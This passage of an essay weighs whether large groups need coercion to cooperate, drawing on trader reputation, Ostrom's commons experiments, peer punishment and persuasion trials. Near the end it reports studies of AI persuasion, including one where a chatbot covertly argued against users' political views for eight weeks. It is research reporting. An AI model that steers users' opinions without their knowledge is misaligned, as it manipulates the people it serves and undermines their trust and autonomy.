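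Greif also checked the examples his critics cite and found only four lawsuits about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He counted between six and ten Muslim agents or partners, less than 2 per cent of the total. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how much the law mattered. A small number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that courts were useless or that the prospect of being sued was enough to make people pay.

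The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The later version of the critique, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, accepts that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, handled debts and made cheating public. The Maghribi case is reasonable evidence that reputation can restrain a distant agent whom a court would struggle to reach, but poor evidence that a market can do without courts.

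### Exchanges, clubs and payment companies

The early stock markets are a better test, because governments refused to enforce many of their contracts. The economist Edward Stringham, author of *Private Governance* (2015), describes them in an essay for Cato Unbound. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, officials enforced only the simplest share deals and banned much of the rest. Brokers kept trading options and forward contracts (agreements to buy or sell later at a fixed price), and boycotted anyone known to have defaulted.

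Eighteenth-century London was similar. Brokers met in coffeehouses and eventually wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard. Later they turned one coffeehouse into a private club with its own rules on default. Adam Smith thought a dealer who made twenty contracts a day had too much to lose by cheating on one. This is the repeated-trade condition with a very short gap between trades. Stringham's essay shows that these markets survived and grew, but it gives no default rates, so it doesn't show how honest the traders were. The state was also not entirely absent, since the Dutch East India Company, whose shares the Amsterdam brokers traded, held a state charter.

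Diamond dealers have a more formal version. In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had roughly two thousand members. Members agree to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, who keep the case private if the loser pays. If the loser doesn't pay, the club can tell its members and diamond exchanges abroad, and can suspend or expel the dealer. As in the law merchant model, other dealers need to know only who has an unpaid judgment. But New York's courts also enforce arbitration awards, so it is hard to tell how much of the dealers' honesty is due to the club alone.

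Some private enforcers prevent cheating instead of punishing it. Stringham reports that by 2001 fraudsters were taking more than $10 million a month from the payment company PayPal, whose revenue was only $14 million a year. The FBI was little help. PayPal built software that helped its staff spot suspicious accounts, suspended those accounts and covered customers' losses. Futures exchanges likewise stand between buyer and seller and require deposits in advance. These methods don't depend on cheaters caring about their reputations.

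Stringham concludes that private governance made modern markets possible, and distinguishes it from government by saying that people join private clubs by contract and are free to quit. Aaron Ross Powell, a libertarian who likes most of the argument, doubts that this distinction holds when the club governs the place where people live. A gated community charges compulsory fees, hires a single security firm and makes rules for everyone inside, including children born there, who never signed a contract. A resident who objects can vote, complain or move away, much like a citizen of a state that allows people to leave.

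Powell also points out that most of Stringham's cases concern financial assets, where physical force is rarely involved. A broker can leave an exchange without moving house, so the freedom to quit means more there than in a gated town. Even so, we can't infer much about who would stop burglars from success in enforcing share contracts.

### Is exclusion coercion?

All this enforcement by reputation works by excluding cheats, and whether that exclusion is coercion depends partly on how many people refuse to deal with them.

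If one merchant hears that a trader has cheated and declines to buy, but fifty other buyers remain, the trader loses very little and is about as well off as if that merchant had never existed. The merchant's refusal is coercion only under a definition as broad as Hale's.

In a trade-wide boycott, each merchant simply refuses to deal with a trader, but together they can take away the trader's living. If the merchants announce the rule beforehand to deter cheating, they are threatening to leave a cheat worse off than usual, which is coercion in the working sense used here. A libertarian who defines coercion as a violation of rights would disagree, since nobody owes the trader any business. The boycott can also pressure people who have not cheated. In the simplest scheme that Milgrom and colleagues describe, merchants who fail to punish a cheat become targets themselves, so a merchant who thinks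 the accused is innocent may join in out of fear.

Expulsion from the only available market is the sanction that most plausibly counts as coercive. A dealer who has spent twenty years learning to grade diamonds may have no comparable way to earn a living. Access to the only market may even be crucial enough to fall under Hayek's exception for monopolies. The dealer's complaint is weaker for having agreed to the rules on joining, but not by much if nobody can work in the trade without joining. Expulsion can also depend on the state. A club can list defaulters on a blackboard without using force, but it may need trespass law to keep someone off its trading floor.

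Even if a boycott is coercive, a trader who has stolen from a customer has little reason to complain about it. A trader boycotted because of a false rumour has good reason to complain, and may have nowhere to appeal.

### What limits the size of the market

A record-keeper lets strangers trade, but the records cost money. Milgrom and colleagues think that state enforcement eventually replaced private judges largely because it was cheaper. When officials can seize property or jail debtors, merchants don't need to check every partner. If they are right, a growing market may come to rely on coercion even though reputation could have supported it at greater expense. Their model covers only a single trading centre, and they concede that it doesn't explain how news of a cheat reached other towns.

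Closed groups get information more easily but lose trade with outsiders. An outsider who doesn't expect work from other members has less reason to protect his reputation among them. Greif uses this to explain why the Maghribis rarely hired European Jews as agents, even though they thought trade with Europe was highly profitable.

One-off deals are harder still, because there is no future trade to lose. The same problem appears towards the end of a career. In the opening example, a trader with seven periods left has only 47 at stake and does better by cheating, while one with eight left has 51 at stake and stays honest. If partners know when the trader will retire, they will stop trusting the trader before then, which lowers the value of future trade and can make cheating worthwhile even earlier.

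Online, a cheat may not even have to leave. If a new account costs 5 and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, the trader can take 50, open another account and do it again. A large enough entry fee can prevent this. The cheat would pay it one period after the theft, so it has to exceed about 56 to outweigh a gain of 50. Honest newcomers would pay up to 100, the full value of their trade including the first period. But a fee above 56 keeps out honest people who can't raise the money, and making newcomers trade at a discount until they have a record imposes a similar burden.

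None of these remedies helps people who are not trading partners. Suppose a dye works delivers good cloth on time but empties its vats into a river. Its customers have no complaint, and the villagers downstream buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw. They can only hope that customers will act on their behalf, perhaps by paying more for cloth from a cleaner works. Reputation can also make harm to outsiders worse. Firms that fix prices need to trust one another, and they can punish a member who sells too cheaply by threatening to exclude it.

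## Do large groups need coercion to cooperate?

The villagers downstream of the dye works could pool their money to pay for a filter. In a village of thirty households, somebody might collect door to door, and everyone would soon know who had given nothing. Many people doubt that a city of a million could raise the money without a tax. That doubt is the usual form of the causal claim, and three writers supplied most of the argument for it.

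Hobbes held that people won't keep costly promises unless somebody can punish them for breaking them. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that cooperation gets harder as groups grow. The biologist Garrett Hardin, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), argued that appeals to conscience don't help. Put together, the argument runs:

1. People who contribute bear the whole cost of their contribution and get back only a small share of the benefit.
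2. In a large group, one contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone.
3. Appeals to conscience or the common interest change neither of these facts, so they don't secure contributions.
4. A large group therefore gets contributions only through coercion, or through a private reward that non-contributors can't have.

The first premise is true of the money payoffs in any collective problem. The other three are open to evidence.

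Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, quote Olson's conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". Olson thought this held even for unselfish people, since someone who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would look more like a crank than a saint. But a small contribution to a large group, unlike the pail, may do a lot of good. A unit of money that brings 0.02 to each of a hundred people has the same total benefit, 2 units, as one that brings 0.25 to each of eight. An altruist who adds up the benefits therefore has the same reason to give in both cases.

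Olson argued that some large organisations manage without force because they offer members private rewards. Farm organisations, for example, offered cheap insurance. Unions relied more on compulsion. Olson observed that most workers stayed away from union meetings, yet voted overwhelmingly for compulsory membership when they had the chance.

Hardin's example was a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the proceeds from it, while every herder shares the damage from overgrazing. If someone appeals to the herders' consciences, the conscientious ones hold back and the others take the grass. Hardin later wrote in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons* that some of the conscientious herders then see that they are losing out and start grabbing too.

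Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as taxes and parking fines. People may vote for these for the same reason that all ten players with the tripled fund could vote for a fine. The coercion is mutual because it applies to the people who voted for it. It also applies to the people who voted against it, so the agreement is less complete than the phrase suggests.

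### Eight people and a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the third premise directly. Eight players each received 10 tokens a round, or 25 in a second version. A token kept out of the common resource earned 5 cents. Each token put into the resource earned 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group had put in.

The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource, each earning 14 cents. At that point, a player who added another token gained about 7.6 cents and cost the other seven about 7.9 cents in total. If all eight followed their own interest, they would put in 8 tokens each, or 64 in all. Each token would then earn 7 cents, and the group would get only about 40 per cent of the possible gain from the resource.

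*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises the results under different rules. The percentages are shares of the greatest possible gain over leaving the resource alone.

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide alone | 10 | 37% |
| Decide alone | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
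| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines used up the improvement |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on their own fines (four groups) | 25 | 93%, or 90% after fines |

Players who decided alone with 10 tokens did about as badly as the theory of self-interest predicts. With 25 tokens they did much worse than it predicts, and would have earned slightly more by never using the resource. As a rule of thumb, many put in more whenever the last round's return was above 5 cents. The resource became overcrowded, players pulled back, and the cycle repeated.

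The simplest change was to let players talk. They met face to face before each round, agreed on how much everyone should invest, and went back to their terminals to decide in private. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. They could still scold the cheater without knowing who it was. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and Ostrom reports that remarks like this were often enough to stop the cheating. Players broke their agreements in 5 per cent of decisions when they had 10 tokens to invest and 13 per cent when they had 25.

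Hobbes and Hardin expected talk to fail in conditions like these, because nothing stopped anyone from cheating in private. Scolding is a mild sanction, and some people would count it as moral pressure, but it cost the cheats no money. Talk became less effective when players had more tokens to cheat with, so the result doesn't show that talk prevents cheating however strong the temptation.

Fines without talk failed. A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from someone else. Players did this far more than self-interest predicts, since fining someone costs the finer money and benefits everybody. They mostly fined people who had overused the resource, but some who had been fined retaliated against whoever they suspected. Fining worked much better after a single conversation, but the 69 per cent that groups then achieved after costs was not far above the 62 per cent that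 groups achieved by talking repeatedly without fines.

The best results came when players designed the penalties. Six groups that had played earlier versions of the game met to decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four reached an agreement, and their members broke it only 4 per cent of the time. These four groups had done more or less what Hardin recommended, without a government. The two groups that didn't agree got 56 per cent of the maximum gain. Four groups is a small sample, though, and people who can agree on a fine may already be more cooperative.

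### Commons that police themselves

Ostrom's field studies found the same thing on a larger scale. In Nepal, Wai Fung Lam compared more than a hundred irrigation systems. Farmers had built some from mud, rock and timber, and government agencies ran others with concrete and iron headworks. Farmers grew more on the systems they had built, and shared water more equally with the people at the far end of the channel. A later set of 229 systems showed the same pattern. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers elsewhere, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and the other 11 had not organised.

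These cases show that cooperation doesn't need an outside enforcer, though they are often cited as evidence that it doesn't need coercion. In every self-organised system Ostrom's team examined, the users watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. Across 178 groups of forest users, those who monitored more had denser forests, while a separate comparison of 163 forests found that official protected status made no difference. The long-lived systems typically punished first offences very lightly and repeat offences more heavily. A farmer who fears a fine from other farmers is still coerced in the working sense, even without an outside official.

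Hardin eventually narrowed his claim. His Econlib entry predicts ruin for an "unmanaged" commons, which fits the 11 disorganised fishing groups and is consistent with the Nepali farmers' success. The state also had a role in some of the successes. One condition Ostrom associated with survival was government recognition of the users' right to make their own rules.

Users can also choose rules that make cheating easy to spot. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014) gives some examples. Lobster fishers in Maine have permanent spots that everyone knows, so a stranger's pot is easy to notice. Some Alpine villages sort felled wood into equal stacks and draw lots for them, and they allow felling on only one agreed date, so anyone who cuts on another day is plainly breaking the rule.

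An outside inspector would need to visit often to limit overuse as well as people who can talk to one another. Ostrom describes an experiment in Colombia in which people from five villages played a game about cutting wood under an official limit. Each round carried a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, with a fine for going over the limit. These players took more wood than people from five other villages who had no limit but could talk to one another. Inspection that rare is realistic for poor rural areas, but the experiment provides little evidence about what a well-funded inspectorate could do.

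### Who pays for the punishing?

If villagers have to punish one another, someone has to pay for the punishment. In the ten-person game with the tripled fund, a lone free rider gains 7 units, so a penalty of 7.2 should be enough to make them contribute. If taking 3 units from someone costs the punisher 1, the penalty costs 2.4. If the free rider then gives all 10 units in every later round, everyone receives 3 more per round, so a single punisher can recover the cost in one round. But the other eight contributors receive the same 3 without paying anything toward the penalty, so each of them would rather someone else did the punishing.

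Members of a group may leave others to pay for punishing free riders. This is second-order free riding, which the law merchant's rules also had to guard against. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested it in 1986 with groups of four, whose members could give money to a joint project and to a fund for fining whoever gave least. Many people paid into the fund, though a self-interested player would have given to neither, and those who trusted others least paid the most. Yamagishi's explanation was that someone who wants the project to succeed but fears being exploited can do more by helping to deter free riders than by contributing to the project and hoping others do the same.

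In a 2002 experiment with 240 students, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish free riders even when they could not gain from it. Players in groups of four each had 20 units to keep or give to the group, and each unit given returned 0.4 to every member. After seeing what the others had given, players could spend units to take away three times as many from anyone they chose. The groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher would not benefit if a free rider later gave more. More than four in five players still punished at least once. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't.

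Some players even seek out a group that can punish them. In an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported in 2006, players chose in each of thirty rounds between a community with sanctions and one without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, more than nine in ten were in the community with sanctions and contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other community had collapsed. This supports Hardin's idea that self-interested people can come to want mutual coercion. However, the players could switch communities in any round, which is easier than leaving a country.

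### When punishment does more harm than good

These experiments suggest that second-order free riding is less of an obstacle than theory implies. A bigger problem may be that people punish too much, or punish the wrong people. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same game in sixteen cities. In some, such as Boston, players punished mainly free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also punished many people who had given at least as much as they had, possibly in revenge for earlier fines. Punishment did little to increase cooperation there. Punishing people who had contributed their share was more common where the rule of law was weak and surveys found more tolerance of things like tax evasion.

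The payoffs also matter. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment in which each extra contribution was worth a different amount from the one before, as in a real fishery. Talking helped the players a good deal, but peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could talk. In the 1992 experiments, by contrast, talk and fines together did somewhat better than talk alone.

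Most earlier studies changed one or two features of the game at a time, which makes conflicts like this one hard to resolve. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied fourteen features at once. They recruited 7,100 people online to play in groups of 2 to 20 under 360 sets of conditions, and ran each version of the game both with and without peer punishment.

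Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had. But it also used up money, and average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody gives everything. A second wave of experiments found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about be chance. The effect also varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment cut the earnings score by 44 per cent in one setting and raised it by 29 per cent in another.

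Whether players could chat was the best predictor of how well groups did with punishment, with more than three times the weight of any other feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, so it needs to punish less later. The price of punishing and the size of the penalty, which researchers had studied heavily, hardly affected the predictions. Experts forecast the results no better than members of the public.

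The 73 per cent is what people gave when nobody could punish them. Some of these groups could chat, and in some the money began in the common fund and players had to withdraw it, but neither condition is coercion. A strict reader of Olson would reply that twenty people is not a large group.

The philosopher Francesco Guala raised a different doubt in 2012, about whether people punish outside the laboratory as they do in it. Punishers in experiments only press a button, and their targets can't take revenge after the session. Guala found little evidence from small societies that individuals make large sacrifices to punish free riders on everyone's behalf. People there gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them or deal with them as a group, which spreads the burden and makes revenge harder. If Guala is right, peer punishment experiments show that people are willing to punish, but not that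 such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. His objection applies less to Ostrom's farmers, because they appointed monitors and penalised offenders under rules they had agreed beforehand.

### What changes with size

Experiments with groups of four or eight can't test Olson's premise about large groups. Weimann and colleagues connected laboratories in four German cities so that 60 or 100 students could play together. The students received 1.20 euros in each of ten rounds and could not talk to or punish one another.

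| Group size | Return to each member per unit given | Total return per unit | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong, because large groups gave in much the same way as small ones even though each unit returned almost nothing to the giver. Their conclusion is fair if Olson's prediction is that members of large groups give nothing, but the table gives more support to a weaker version of his view. Each unit given doubled in value both in the groups of 8 and in the groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, but the larger groups gave half as much on average.

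But when the return to each member was fixed, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60. *Group Size and the (In)Efficiency of Pure Public Good Provision*, an earlier internet experiment with 1,110 members of the general public, found the same pattern. Its groups of 100 were about 10 per cent more efficient than its groups of 10. The effect of group size therefore depends on the kind of good. A flood warning is worth as much to each household however many others hear it, and people may be more willing to pay for it when there are more households. Olson's pessimism has more support when members must split a fixed sum, because each share shrinks as the group grows.

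Group size also made little difference to how contributions fell. Urs Fischbacher and Gächter explained this decline in 2010. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but give a little less than the average they last saw. The average drops, they adjust to it, and it drops again. In the groups of 8 above, it fell by about an eighth each round. This can happen even if everyone is fairly willing to contribute, though Hardin blamed it on a few selfish people.

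It may be partly an effect of the laboratory. In *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues asked groups of up to 60 to contribute money, which was used to buy and withdraw real European emission permits. Players responded to one another in the first few rounds and then kept their contributions steady, perhaps because they saw themselves as part of a much larger public outside the room. The paper also cites a natural experiment by Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu, who found that when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia for about a year, contributors who still had access wrote less, apparently because their audience had shrunk. Olson would predict the opposite. The finding may not extend to public goods such as sewers, since people can enjoy writing an article but rarely enjoy paying for a sewer.

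Similar groups can also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports a public goods experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Some groups settled into high contributions and others into low ones, and they stayed there. One would expect this if people mainly respond to what they see others do. If so, a threat of punishment might matter most at the start, when nobody knows which path the group will take.

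Talking helps small groups cooperate, but it gets harder as groups grow. Janssen and colleagues had groups of five gather tokens from a shared screen, where the tokens grew back only if players left enough of them. In one version, groups collected an average of 271 tokens per round without talking and 480 after four minutes of free chat, out of an estimated maximum of 665. In other versions, players had to stop harvesting to type, and some could message only players near them on the screen. Chat still helped, but significantly less. Communication is even more limited among a million taxpayers, most of whom will never talk to each other.

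Punishing also costs more in a larger group. Suppose the game with the tripled fund has a hundred players instead of ten, so that each unit given returns only 0.03 to each player. A free rider then gains 9.7 by keeping all 10 units. A penalty of 9.9 would deter this and cost the punisher 3.3. But a reformed free rider adds only 0.3 per round to each other player's return, so a lone punisher needs eleven rounds to break even, compared with one round in the group of ten.

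If the other 99 players shared the cost, each would pay about a thirtieth of a unit and receive nine times that in the first round. All of them have good reason to want a guard, but each also has a reason to let the others pay for one. A small village can deal with that by noticing who hasn't paid. A large group can give the guard the power to fine people who don't pay the guard's wages, which is roughly how a tax works. It can also divide into smaller groups. For resources too big for one community, Ostrom found that the durable arrangements had several layers, with small groups watching their own members and larger bodies handling what the small ones couldn't.

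## What persuasion can and cannot do

A city in a drought usually asks its residents to save water before it fines anybody. If they use less, the city may have persuaded them in any of four ways:

- Correction. People learn something about their own interest, such as what a dripping tap adds to their bill.
- Assurance. People who were willing to save if others did learn that others are saving.
- A norm. People learn what their neighbours do or approve of, and would rather not be the odd one out.
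- Moral appeal. People come to think they ought to save, perhaps because a hospital will run short if they don't.

Correcting people's misunderstandings can't solve a true free-rider problem. Someone who gives to the tripled fund out of confusion has a reason to stop once they understand the payoffs. Correction helps when contributing is already in people's own interest, as in the two-player version of that game.

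Assurance can get the sea wall built, but it gives a self-interested player no reason to contribute to the tripled fund.

Only norms and moral appeals can outweigh the 7 units that a player gains by keeping everything, because they add shame, pride or concern for others. Many of the people they move feel bound only while others do their part, so they also need assurance that others will. The legal scholar Yuval Feldman, in *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?*, cites estimates that such conditional cooperators make up between 25 and 62 per cent of participants in public goods experiments. The practical effect of a norm or an appeal depends on how much self-interest it can outweigh, in how many people, and for how long.

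### Comparing households with their neighbours

The American company Opower mails households reports that compare their electricity use with that of about a hundred similar homes nearby and give tips for using less. Opower and its client utilities chose the recipients at random, so researchers could measure the effect well. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed trials covering 600,000 households and found that the reports cut electricity use by 2.0 per cent on average. The heaviest users cut back most. A short-run price rise of 11 to 20 per cent would have been needed to achieve the same average cut. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Opower* that the cut ranged from 1.4 to 3.3 per cent across twelve utilities.

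The reports combine several kinds of persuasion. A family that discovers it uses far more than its neighbours may feel embarrassed or realise that it is wasting money. The norm alone could therefore account for less than the full 2 per cent.

*The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) follows the three longest-running Opower programmes, with 234,000 households. One utility had meters that recorded energy use every day. Households there used less energy within days of each early report, but their savings then faded so quickly that they might have disappeared within a few months without further reports. This cycle weakened as the reports continued. After about two years, Opower stopped sending reports to a randomly chosen group, and their savings shrank by only 10 to 20 per cent a year. Allcott and Rogers think people had by then formed habits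 or bought more efficient equipment. Households that kept getting reports still saved 50 to 60 per cent more than those whose reports had stopped.

### An appeal and a price in Kyoto

Electricity costs most to supply on hot afternoons and cold evenings, when demand peaks. Households normally pay the same price at all hours, so they have little reason of their own to use less then. In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) tested two ways of reducing peak use among 691 households in Kyoto prefecture in 2012 and 2013. The day before each expected peak, 154 households got a message asking them to use less during the peak hours. They had already heard that society would need substantial savings at such times. Another 384 got a similar message but also had to pay 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour during the peak instead of about 25. The remaining 153 got neither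 the message nor the higher price.

The researchers grouped the peak days into cycles of three. The table shows the cut in peak-hour use compared with households that got neither treatment.

| Cycle | Appeal, summer | Price, summer | Appeal, winter | Price, winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 18% | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 3% | 15% |
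| 5 | 0% | 12% | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | – | – | 2% | 16% |
| 7 | – | – | 1% | 15% |

The appeal worked for about three days. After that, its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. After a three-month gap, the effect returned in full, then faded just as quickly. The effect of the higher price lasted through both seasons, though it declined somewhat at the end of the summer, perhaps because cooler September weather left less air conditioning to turn off. Households that had faced the higher price also kept saving after it ended, while those that had only received appeals did not.

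The comparison isn't quite fair, because the price rises were enormous. Judging by how these households responded to price, a rise of about a quarter would have matched the appeal's average effect over the summer, and a rise of more than 80 per cent would have matched its effect in the first three days. That is a large effect for a text message, but the households were volunteers from an area where the researchers had written to more than 40,000 customers, so they may have been unusually willing to help.

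An appeal therefore suits a rare emergency, such as a power station failing in a heatwave. Fisheries and groundwater need restraint every week, and the Kyoto results give little reason to expect that from appeals. The effects of the Opower reports lasted longer, but the reports encouraged a small saving that also lowered the household's own bill, and habits took two years to form.

### Nudges in journals and in government

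A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler form, that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives roughly as they were. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all 126 suitable trials that two large American "nudge units" had run for governments. The government trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

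About 70 per cent of the difference between the journal and government results comes from selective publication. Small trials give erratic results, and if researchers mostly publish the ones that seem to work, the published average will be too high. DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, *RCTs to Scale*, reports that the typical nudge in the journals reached 484 people and the typical government one about 10,000. Most of the rest comes from the kind of nudge. Academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

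An increase of 1.4 points means that 14 people in every thousand did something they otherwise wouldn't have. That can be excellent value, because changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing. But many of these nudges were corrections or reminders, such as a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a retirement savings plan. If so few people act on a letter about their own pension, a similar letter is unlikely to persuade many to give something up for strangers. Letters about unpaid tax are different because people who ignore them usually face a penalty.

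DellaVigna and Linos's averages exclude changes to the default option, where people are enrolled unless they opt out. These changes tend to have larger effects, but they give a factory owner no reason to keep paying for a filter after noticing the cost.

### Distancing before the lockdowns

The response to COVID-19 might suggest that people will accept far larger sacrifices without coercion. Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* used phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020 to compare places in the same commuting area that had different legal restrictions (the method is described in NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*). Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the restrictions explained only 7 of those points. People had begun to stay away before the orders came, and visits recovered by an equally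 modest amount when states repealed them.

The 7 points measure what the orders added once people were already frightened. If an order in one county also alarmed people in a neighboring county, the comparison would miss that part of its effect, but most of the fall was still voluntary.

Staying at home during the epidemic is weak evidence of altruism, because it also protected the person who stayed. Suppose a trip to a crowded shop is worth 10 to a shopper, while the risk of infection does 15 of harm to the shopper and another 15 to other people. A selfish shopper stays at home. Later the virus becomes rarer and each harm falls to 6. The selfish shopper now goes, although the trip's total harm of 12 exceeds its benefit of 10, so a collective problem exists only in this later period.

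Goolsbee and Syverson's results fit self-protection well. Visits fell more in counties where more people had died, and customers moved from large, busy shops to smaller, quieter ones. Some customers were surely also thinking of elderly relatives or strangers, but we can't separate these motives using visit counts. The episode is better evidence that correction can be powerful, because people who learned that shopping had become dangerous changed their behaviour quickly, at great sacrifice, and mostly without orders.

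### What vaccine passes added

Vaccination also protects the person who gets it, and by the summer of 2021 most people who wanted that protection had been able to get vaccinated. Campaigns were slowing in France, Germany and Italy. All three governments then announced passes that people would need to enter places such as restaurants and bars. To get a pass, people had to show proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test.

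*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) estimates what uptake would have been without the passes. It uses a model in which some people adopt a new product independently and others copy them, and projects uptake forward from the day of each announcement. The table shows the share of the whole population with at least one dose.

| Country | At the announcement | End of 2021, estimate without a pass | End of 2021, actual |
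| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 53.8% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
| Italy | 61.6% | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| Germany | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.5% |

On these figures, the passes account for slightly more than half of the later rise in each country (13.0 points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany). Persuasion was still working, but more slowly. In France and Italy, which had figures by age, the passes had a larger effect on younger people, perhaps because they had less to fear from the disease and so fewer of them had already acted out of self-interest.

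The estimates depend on the model, and Oliu-Barton and colleagues warn that their results can't directly establish cause. The Delta variant was spreading at the same time and may have frightened some people into getting vaccinated. A comparison with countries that had no passes gave consistent results up to September, when too few such countries were left. The German result is the least secure. An analysis in *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review of this research, found extra doses in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland but no significant change in Germany or Denmark.

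The passes were coercive in the working sense, because a law that makes every café turn someone away threatens to leave that person worse off. They were milder than a fine, at least while people could show a negative test instead of getting vaccinated. Oliu-Barton and colleagues present passes as a gentler alternative to mandates because they stress the benefits of vaccination instead of punishing refusal.

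### Could artificial intelligence persuade people better?

Most of these trials used letters, text messages and public announcements, and a better persuader might achieve more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against people with good reason to be persuasive, including champion debaters offered cash bonuses. In conversations about British policy, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Its advantage came from writing faster and making more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

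In another of their experiments, which used real money, participants chatted with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Such an explanation directly answers Olson's worry that a single contribution makes no difference, at least for people who already want to help.

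When the researchers offered the same people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect from either kind of conversation. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People must also be willing to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Their support moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive index detected a small shift. Another group used an ordinary version and then had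 one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert version failed partly because it rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. But people who were more likely to see it weren't more persuaded, so a passing remark may be a weak form of argument. Participants given the covert version were also less willing to keep using the chatbot.

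These results suggest that one conversation can do more than previously estimated, but they don't show that persuasion can sustain costly compliance. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected pound once is very different from paying every month to filter a factory's waste while a competitor doesn't. An AI could repeat its appeal cheaply, but the Kyoto households stopped responding to repeated appeals within days. Neither AI experiment tested whether people would keep paying.

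AI persuasion could matter more for decisions that people make only once, such as getting vaccinated or voting for a tax. A group that can't be persuaded to keep contributing for years might be persuaded to vote for a rule that makes everyone contribute. But opponents could use the same technology, and the effect would have to last until polling day.

### What 90 per cent compliance achieves

Even very successful persuasion fails to move some people, and how much they matter depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a hundred factories each put 10 tonnes of waste a year into a lake, and a campaign persuades ninety of them to halve their waste. The total falls from 1,000 tonnes to 550, compared with 500 if all had complied. If each tonne does the same damage, the campaign achieves 90 per cent of the benefit of full compliance. If damage rises with the square of the total, it achieves 93 per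 cent, because the first tonnes cut prevent more damage than later ones.

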